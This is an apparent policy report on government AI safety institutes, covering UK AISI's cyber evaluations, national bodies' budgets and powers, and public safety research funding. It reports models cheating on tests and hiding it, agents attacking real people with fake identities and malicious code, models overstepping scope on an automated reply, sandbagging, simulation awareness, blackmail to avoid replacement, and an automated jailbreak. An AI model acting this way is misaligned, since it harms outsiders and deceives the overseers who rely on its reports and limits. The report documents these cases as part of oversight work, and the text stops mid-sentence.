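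The level of the horizon is much less certain than its direction. The institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model does this, the suite can show that it has passed a certain point but not by how much.

### When a low score misleads

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't bring it out. When UK AISI measures time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for its ranges. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 did not reach a perfect score on one of the six long tasks. When the institute removed the limit, the model solved that task on every attempt.

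The institute argues that a fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, and that without it success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. That defence is fair as long as people use the figure to follow a trend. However, AISI has also found that raising the limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so even the doubling time partly depends on the limit.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The institute has run an exercise to evaluate ten methods of detecting it. To address weak elicitation more generally, the institute uses larger budgets on its ranges and describes its results as the least a model can do. Such results work well as warnings, but they are less help to a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because that argument depends on the most the model can do.

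### When a high score misleads

Models sometimes succeed by breaking the rules of the test. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model took it as a shortcut to the goal and it was outside the task's scope or against its rules. Some models searched online for solutions. Others attacked a machine that was not the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

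GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute used another AI model to find the attempts and regards the rates as minimums because that model may have missed some. The institute found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

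When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The institute checks for cheating by having people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. The qualification is necessary because the reviewers may have missed some cases. The US centre, CAISI, has the same problem, and NIST says that CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

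In one case, the institute accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. The attempt failed, and the institute tightened its security. It published this account on 21 July 2026, four days before a more serious series of events began.

### The July 2026 runs

In late July the institute tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and that the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

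The most serious incident involved one agent's attempt to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities, which it used to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm but admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

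The institute's security team noticed the incident on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within about an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the team disclosed the incident on 4 August.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Wilson intervals for these rates would not be valid, because the calculation requires independent runs and these were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

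Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. Some agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not forbidden them to use the internet in this way because it had not thought such instructions necessary. It could not say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

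The programmer Simon Willison reasonably found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers had attacked real targets. AISI had already said in its report that this set-up was common practice among evaluators, and conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. The impossible task and its security alert look like a warning that AISI should have acted on more broadly.

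Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, and here people outside the institute bore the risk without agreeing to it. The institute promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that tasks are solvable. It also planned an independent review by METR.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Simulating the outside world is a safer way to study this behaviour. The institute did this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated open-source software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

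This time the institute told Astra more clearly that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

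Those percentages apply to one kind of situation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged 73 times. Because Astra looks better than its predecessor in this simulation but worse in the other, neither can show which model people should trust more in general.

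The institute named *simulation awareness* as the main limitation of its result. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave better than it would in the real world because it infers that somebody may be watching, or worse because it infers that nothing is at stake. The institute has some evidence of how much models can detect. In April 2026 it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment, and the agent identified which organisation was testing it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

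A related dispute concerns tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its operators. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covered criticism by the institute's researchers and replies from people who run such tests. In one well-known study, Anthropic's researchers kept closing off a model's harmless options until blackmail looked like the best way to avoid being replaced. One of them, Lynch, replied that the model could always have accepted replacement. That is true, and the study shows that blackmail is possible, but it gives little idea of how often a model would resort to it in ordinary use.

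For the Astra tests, the institute reviewed transcripts and compared the model's behaviour with earlier incidents. It concluded that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The July runs make this believable, since other models had done much the same to real people. But the institute acknowledged that past incidents don't help it predict entirely new kinds of failure, and it has no solution yet.

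### Simulated networks and real ones

The Last Ones range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI promised harder ranges.

Zero Energy was the hardest of these ranges by December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The designers added modern protections and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password without hints.

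GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute ran the tests with the internet off. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reported that it also monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds. Turning the internet off protects outsiders, but it may have made the task harder, since a real attacker would have internet access.

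Other features made the test easier. The range had automatic defences but no security team to respond to them, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result therefore shows what the models could do after getting a foothold, not that they could have broken in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

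Even a realistic range is useful only until models can solve it every time. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Five months is slightly longer than the doubling time the institute estimated in February. At that pace, a range can become much easier for the best models while it is being built. The institute keeps building harder ranges and probably has no alternative, but it will often have to report that a model's ability exceeds what its ranges can measure.

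### From a result to a policy

The NCSC drew a limited conclusion from Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

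He told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, take unneeded systems off the internet, and review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. He acknowledged that none of the measures was new. They would protect against human attackers too, so they make sense even if the test exaggerates what the models can do.

Haigh's forecast is less well supported. He said that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months and that they would therefore probably gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. UK AISI had measured a similar lag earlier in 2026, but cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Astra is a further jump beyond those two models.

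High scores also don't mean that a model will cause damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Whether a model causes damage depends partly on safeguards, access limits and what attackers choose to do. A quiet few months therefore doesn't show that the scores were wrong, only that scores alone are not enough to forecast attacks.

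A government that wanted to block a model's release would need more evidence than Zero Energy provides. It would want to know how the model performs with its safeguards on and against a network that people are watching. It would also want to know how much the model adds to what a skilled human attacker can already do. Help Net Security noted that the institute had not measured this added capability.

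## How do the national bodies differ in mandate, money and power?

Of the public bodies that test advanced AI, only the EU's AI Office has the power to give developers orders. The others differ mostly in how much they can find out for themselves, which depends on money and staff. The budgets and staff numbers in the table come from different years, and some are figures that governments announced as plans. A dash marks a missing figure.

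| Body | Host | Founded | Budget | Staff | Main tasks | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | November 2023 | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Tests models, researches safeguards, funds outside research | None |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | November 2023 | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years | Perhaps around 30 | Tests American and foreign models, drafts voluntary guidance | None |
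| EU: AI Office | European Commission | May 2024 | — | Over 140 planned | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and evaluates them | Can demand information, access and changes; the Commission can fine |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | — | About 23 in an early count | Coordinates ministries, writes guidance | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | 10–20bn won a year planned | At least 30 planned | Evaluation and research | None |
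| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, from a centre opened in 2022 | S$10m a year | — | Research on safety and testing | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years | — | Research, partly through a partner institute | None |
| France: INESIA | Prime Minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | January 2025 | — | — | Coordinates evaluation by existing public bodies | None of its own |
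| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Announced January 2025 | Possibly 200m rupees to start | — | Research through universities and companies | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9m over four years | — | Tests AI and advises government | None |
| Kenya | Not announced | Agreed to join the Network | — | — | Not announced | Not announced |

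### Comparing the budgets

UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in the Indian Express from May 2026, gives £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing and compares it with about $10 million for the US centre. The £360 million must cover several years, while the $10 million covers one, so the comparison makes the gap look more than five times as large as it is.

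The annual budget gap is still large. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the US centre gets about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says the UK institute has almost six times as much. The estimates differ because only the second includes a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computing, lent it another $10 million over two years, bringing this year's total to about $15 million. The UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the New York Times' exchange rate, which is nearly nine times the US budget without the loan and nearly six times the budget with it.

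According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. Its funding has stayed flat while models have become far more capable. A House bill would double that funding to $20 million, but its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year.

British funding is growing. The government pledged £240 million to the institute in its 2025 spending review, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, enough for about three and a half years at the current rate of spending. It added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't say how many years the money covers. The addition would raise the annual budget by nearly half if spent over four years, or nearly triple that year's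 budget if spent in one.

The US centre's budget is about the same as those of institutes in several much smaller countries, with Britain the exception. Canada's institute gets an average of C$10 million a year and Australia's about A$7.5 million. In US dollars, the budgets of these two institutes and those in Singapore and South Korea are each very roughly $5 million to $15 million a year. The US figure is still hard to defend, because most of the leading developers are in the US.

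The extra money mostly pays for staff. Running a test can be cheap, but building a hard one like Zero Energy takes skilled staff months. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short spells in government before they return to industry.

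Staff numbers are less well documented. Transformer reported that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. Since UK AISI claims over 100 technical staff, the US centre probably has around 30 people, or somewhat more if Transformer also counted the British policy and operations teams.

### The UK: a laboratory inside government

The UK institute does most of its testing itself. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. New York Times reporters watched four of them test a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot gave the instructions. The institute also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion.

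The AI Security Institute has a broad mandate. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute also studies whether AI systems could manipulate people or weaken their autonomy, and how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI.

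This set-up has helped the institute work quickly. In April 2026, it published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. At the time, it was the only government body outside the US that Anthropic had allowed to test Mythos Preview. With the same access, an institute without its own laboratory could have had far less to report after six days.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute moved out of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, had decided to break up. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced on 22 July that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly reported that a minister, Ruth Anderson, said it would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two accounts are consistent, because this new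 office contains Number 10 and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister. In mid-October the institute's website still described it as part of its former department.

The move brings the institute closer to the people who can act on its findings. It was already well connected. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute had more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

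Being close to the Prime Minister may make it harder for the institute to stay neutral. The same reorganisation gave the Cabinet Office the job of getting the civil service to use AI, and created an AI Taskforce to pursue growth and public sector reform. If the institute reports that a popular model is dangerous, the officials who want to use that model will be close colleagues of the institute's staff. This was already a risk in the science department, which handled both safety and adoption, but it matters more when the Prime Minister's office is in charge of the growth plan.

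The institute also has no legal right to see a model. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models under voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was confident that this testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He is right to be cautious, because a bigger budget would not help the institute if developers stopped sharing their models.

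### The US: a small unit in a standards agency

The US centre is part of NIST, which does much more than test frontier models. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised in September 2026, describes the agency's AI work as research, testing, developing guidelines and standards, and helping to apply good practice. The centre's job includes managing agreements with developers, testing American and foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating other federal agencies on AI risks.

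A standards agency is a sensible place for some of this work. Companies are used to working with NIST on voluntary standards, and it can't fine them, so their engineers have less reason to be guarded. NIST can also turn a test into guidance that many companies follow. Developing guidance is slower than reporting a flaw to one developer, and it works poorly if the guidance is out of date by the time companies agree on it.

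Transformer wrote that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as some of the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But by Transformer's account, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that the centre had only a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and its director learned what the model could do, but the outcome depended on a struggle among the President's advisers and several business leaders. The White House has since drawn the centre closer, which could give it more influence but has also raised concerns about its independence.

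Transformer also compared what the two countries' testers had found. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This is a rough measure, because developers choose what to publish and governments can share findings privately, but the difference is consistent with the two budgets. The US centre seems more likely to lack people than skill, since it found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

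The centre also has a diplomatic task that the British institute doesn't. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said the centre would represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This task makes the centre a less neutral partner for the EU, which regulates American technology, and may also conflict with safety testing at home. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

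### Japan, France and others: coordinating existing bodies

Most of the other countries built their institutes out of existing organisations. The clearest example is France's INESIA, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. France did not create a new legal body for it, and the members keep their own staff and duties.

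Japan's institute is a small secretariat of about 23 people in six teams. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on cybersecurity and software, and a council and a steering committee oversee it. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, previously worked for IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan. The secretariat is too small to build a series of cyber ranges, but it can keep a dozen ministries from writing conflicting guidance.

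India calls its version a hub-and-spoke model. A small centre sets projects, and universities, companies and other partners carry them out, with an emphasis on Indian data and languages. In October 2024, the ministry consulted civil society groups and technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It then decided to focus on standards and on identifying risks and harms, rather than on regulation.

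Singapore, South Korea and Canada fit this type less well. Singapore gave a new role to a university research centre. South Korea placed its institute inside a large public research laboratory, with a planned staff of at least 30, so it is partly a small laboratory itself. Canada's institute is in a ministry but does some of its research with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds scientists across the country. Australia's institute is also in a ministry, and its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the air force.

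Building on existing bodies is cheap and can be quick. Singapore already had researchers and premises when it designated its institute. A country also gets expertise that would take years to build. Staff at a measurement laboratory already know how to check whether a test gives consistent results. Local researchers are also better placed than British researchers to notice when a model gives dangerous advice in Hindi or Korean.

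This type is weaker when a new model needs a thorough assessment within days. The best specialists may work for a partner organisation with other priorities, and partners may need to agree on who does what before testing starts. Small institutes can reuse software and tests from the UK, but then they can only find the problems those tests were designed to detect.

The effect of coordination on an institute's neutrality is less clear. One minister or company has a harder time influencing several independent partners than a single office, but each partner can assume that another is responsible for an awkward finding. Companies that help carry out the research, as in India, also have an interest in its conclusions.

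### The EU: a regulator that also evaluates

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only some of its planned staff of over 140 work on the safety of advanced models. Others write guidance on the rest of the AI Act, fund research or promote the use of AI in Europe, so the total isn't comparable with the UK institute's smaller headcount.

The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. For example, they must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

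These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now take the following steps:

1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand the documents that the law requires a company to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If that information is not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The company must give access, which can include the source code.
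3. **Require changes.** The Commission can ask the company to comply with the law. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, it can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fine the company.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can face a fine for breaking its duties, giving false information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required change.

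For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it can be much more than 3% of turnover.

The Commission doesn't seem to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market under these powers so far. Either step would be surprising at this point, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. It may have requested information without announcing it. Before August 2026 the Office relied mainly on persuasion. It oversaw a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties.

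On paper, the EU has solved the main problem with voluntary testing, because it can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores a serious finding. Even without a fine, the prospect of an inspection may lead companies to keep better records and fix problems early. But companies can challenge fines in court, so the AI Office, unlike a laboratory, needs evidence that will hold up there. If a model changes every few months, the version at issue may be obsolete before the case ends.

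The AI Office's powers also depend on the European market. It has little leverage over a developer that releases a model only to selected American organisations. In April 2026, four months before the EU's powers were due to start, Anthropic let a British institute with no legal powers test Mythos Preview, while the AI Office did not have access. At that point, a reputation for useful testing did more to secure access than the EU's forthcoming powers. Whether that remains true will depend on how much European customers matter to developers and whether the Office hires enough people who can examine a model once it gets one.

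The Commission's neutrality is also open to question. The scientific panel can warn the Office independently, but the Commission makes the decisions, and it wants Europe to use more AI. Most companies with the most powerful models are American, so a large fine could easily become part of a trade dispute. The Commission might then be tempted to go easier on a company than the evidence justifies, or struggle to convince the US government that it fined the company for safety reasons.

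### Proposals to give testers more power

Some American lawmakers want to move their centre towards the regulatory model. Obernolte's smaller bill would write the centre into law, making it harder for a future administration to close. The bill would also order a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST and give it more powers.

A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would authorise $100 million and let the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft had little chance of passing when Transformer described it in July 2026, and members of Congress were trying to pass parts of it separately.

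The British government has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in Narayan's words. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, pointed out that Narayan's plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even the proposed duty to report incidents might fall on operators of essential services rather than AI companies. Her criticism seems fair, since the government had so far mainly committed money. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that this includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

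Australia is keeping rule-making separate from its safety institute. In July 2026 it set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design an Australian AI standard and put it into law. The department's publication *Office of AI* lists mandatory requirements for large data centres, including on energy and water use, and strong copyright protection for Australian creators. These are legal duties, but they concern the resources that go into AI, so a data centre could meet all of them while running a model the institute considers dangerous.

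## What safety research do governments pay for, and who sets its priorities?

Governments also pay for AI safety research outside their institutes, mostly at universities and non-profits. In the best-documented programmes, which are British and Canadian, ministers set the budget and a few specialists choose the research questions. But in late 2026, governments picked some recipients and topics themselves.

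| Programme | Money | Dates | Who sets the priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27m | Launched July 2025, first grants February 2026 | UK AISI's researchers, with outside advisers |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000–£200,000 per project | Opened March 2025 | UK AISI |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | A programme director at ARIA |
| CIFAR research programme (Canada) | C$27m | Announced November 2024 | CIFAR, under two academic co-directors |
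| LawZero (Canada and Germany) | Up to C$300m | Announced September 2026 | The two governments chose the project, LawZero runs it |

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million (about $20 million), a large sum for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and also Transformer's main funder, had given the field about $12 million the year before. More backers joined, bringing the total to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropies, and the Canadian and Australian institutes also support the project.

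UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from two questions: how to stop an AI system from endangering collective security even if it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try. Under these, the institute lists narrower problems for each discipline, so that an economist or a statistician can find a suitable one. It admits that some parts of the list are more detailed mainly because the institute and its collaborators have worked on them more. It accepts proposals on other problems, but an academic who wants a grant has a reason to choose a well-described one, so the institute's past interests probably influence what outsiders study.

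Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the institute scored on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. UK AISI's *How to apply* listed one week between the deadline and the first results. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so meeting that schedule would have required scoring over 100 a day. It shortlisted 101 applicants and gave each a "research sponsor" to help improve the full proposal over four weeks. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

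Sixty projects won funding, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This protects public money but is awkward for a small group that has to pay salaries before the grant money arrives.

The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Such interruptions matter in a field trying to attract new people, because academics hire students and plan projects years ahead.

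The institute's other grants are smaller and cover more kinds of risk. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which supports work on problems such as cyber-attacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids.

### Safeguarded AI

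The larger British programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs ambitious research it thinks is unlikely to succeed without its help. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. One programme director has much more personal control over this money than any one person has over a grant panel's decisions.

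The first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, and offered up to five teams three and a half months' funding to prepare full proposals.

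ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, which presumably disappointed the teams writing proposals. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have selected nobody, because he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. If Dalrymple's forecast was right, the decision avoided spending £18 million on work that others would do anyway, and few public funders could have acted so quickly.

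ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with eight projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds software. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate "red team" attacks what they build. In December 2026 ARIA was accepting further proposals at any time and reviewing them every quarter.

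The early results are mostly groundwork. For example, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified where AI with guarantees might help.

### Canada's broader programme

Canada divides its institute's research between the National Research Council and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) says that the council does government-directed work on priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR runs an independent programme with a C$27 million federal grant.

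The co-directors of CIFAR's AI safety programme decided to begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The programme therefore pays for work on discrimination and deepfakes as well as loss of control. Its first ten grants were worth C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

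*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) put the total for 2025 at C$2.4 million across 12 projects. One studied the reliability of 11 leading models, and another is creating safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots. At that rate the grant would last 11 years, so CIFAR will have to spend faster to get results while the questions are still current.

The programme's awards in early 2026 covered a wide range of research. Four projects, each receiving C$165,000 for a year, joined the UK's Alignment Project. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight others from the social sciences and humanities. One will test an Indigenous-led model for governing AI. Another will measure whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' political attitudes more than a single conversation.

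Canada's government has also made larger and more political commitments. In June 2026 it promised a combined total of over C$200 million to the safety institute and the three national AI research institutes, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). In December it gave the safety institute C$2 million for research on cyber defence. *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (Global News, 2026) noted that this came days after the government said an AI-enabled attack had hit some of its systems.

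The biggest commitment is to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, roughly six times the funding of the whole Alignment Project. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* put Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The money will pay for researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. Ministers praised the safety of LawZero's design but talked at least as much about jobs and technological sovereignty. LawZero became a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but government funding will make government pressure harder to avoid.

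### Funding elsewhere

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, awarded $10.9 million to projects on safe machine learning. Open Philanthropy helped pay for these grants, so American public research on AI safety relied partly on private money.

The EU's AI Office offered about €9 million in a 2025 tender for help evaluating risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The tender pays for tests that a regulator can use, and gives researchers less freedom to choose their own questions. Japan's science ministry supports a centre at the National Institute of Informatics that builds Japanese language models and studies ways to make them more transparent and reliable. Singapore's safety funding goes mainly to the university centre that serves as its AI safety institute.

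### Mathematical guarantees

Testing is a poor way to show that a dangerous failure is very rare. If a system passes *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes Canadian grants, including one for better statistics on these rare events.

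A proof can cover every case at once. Suppose a neural network controls a water tank that overflows at 100 litres. Every minute a tenth of the water drains away, and the network decides how much to add. A proof that the tank never overflows has four parts:

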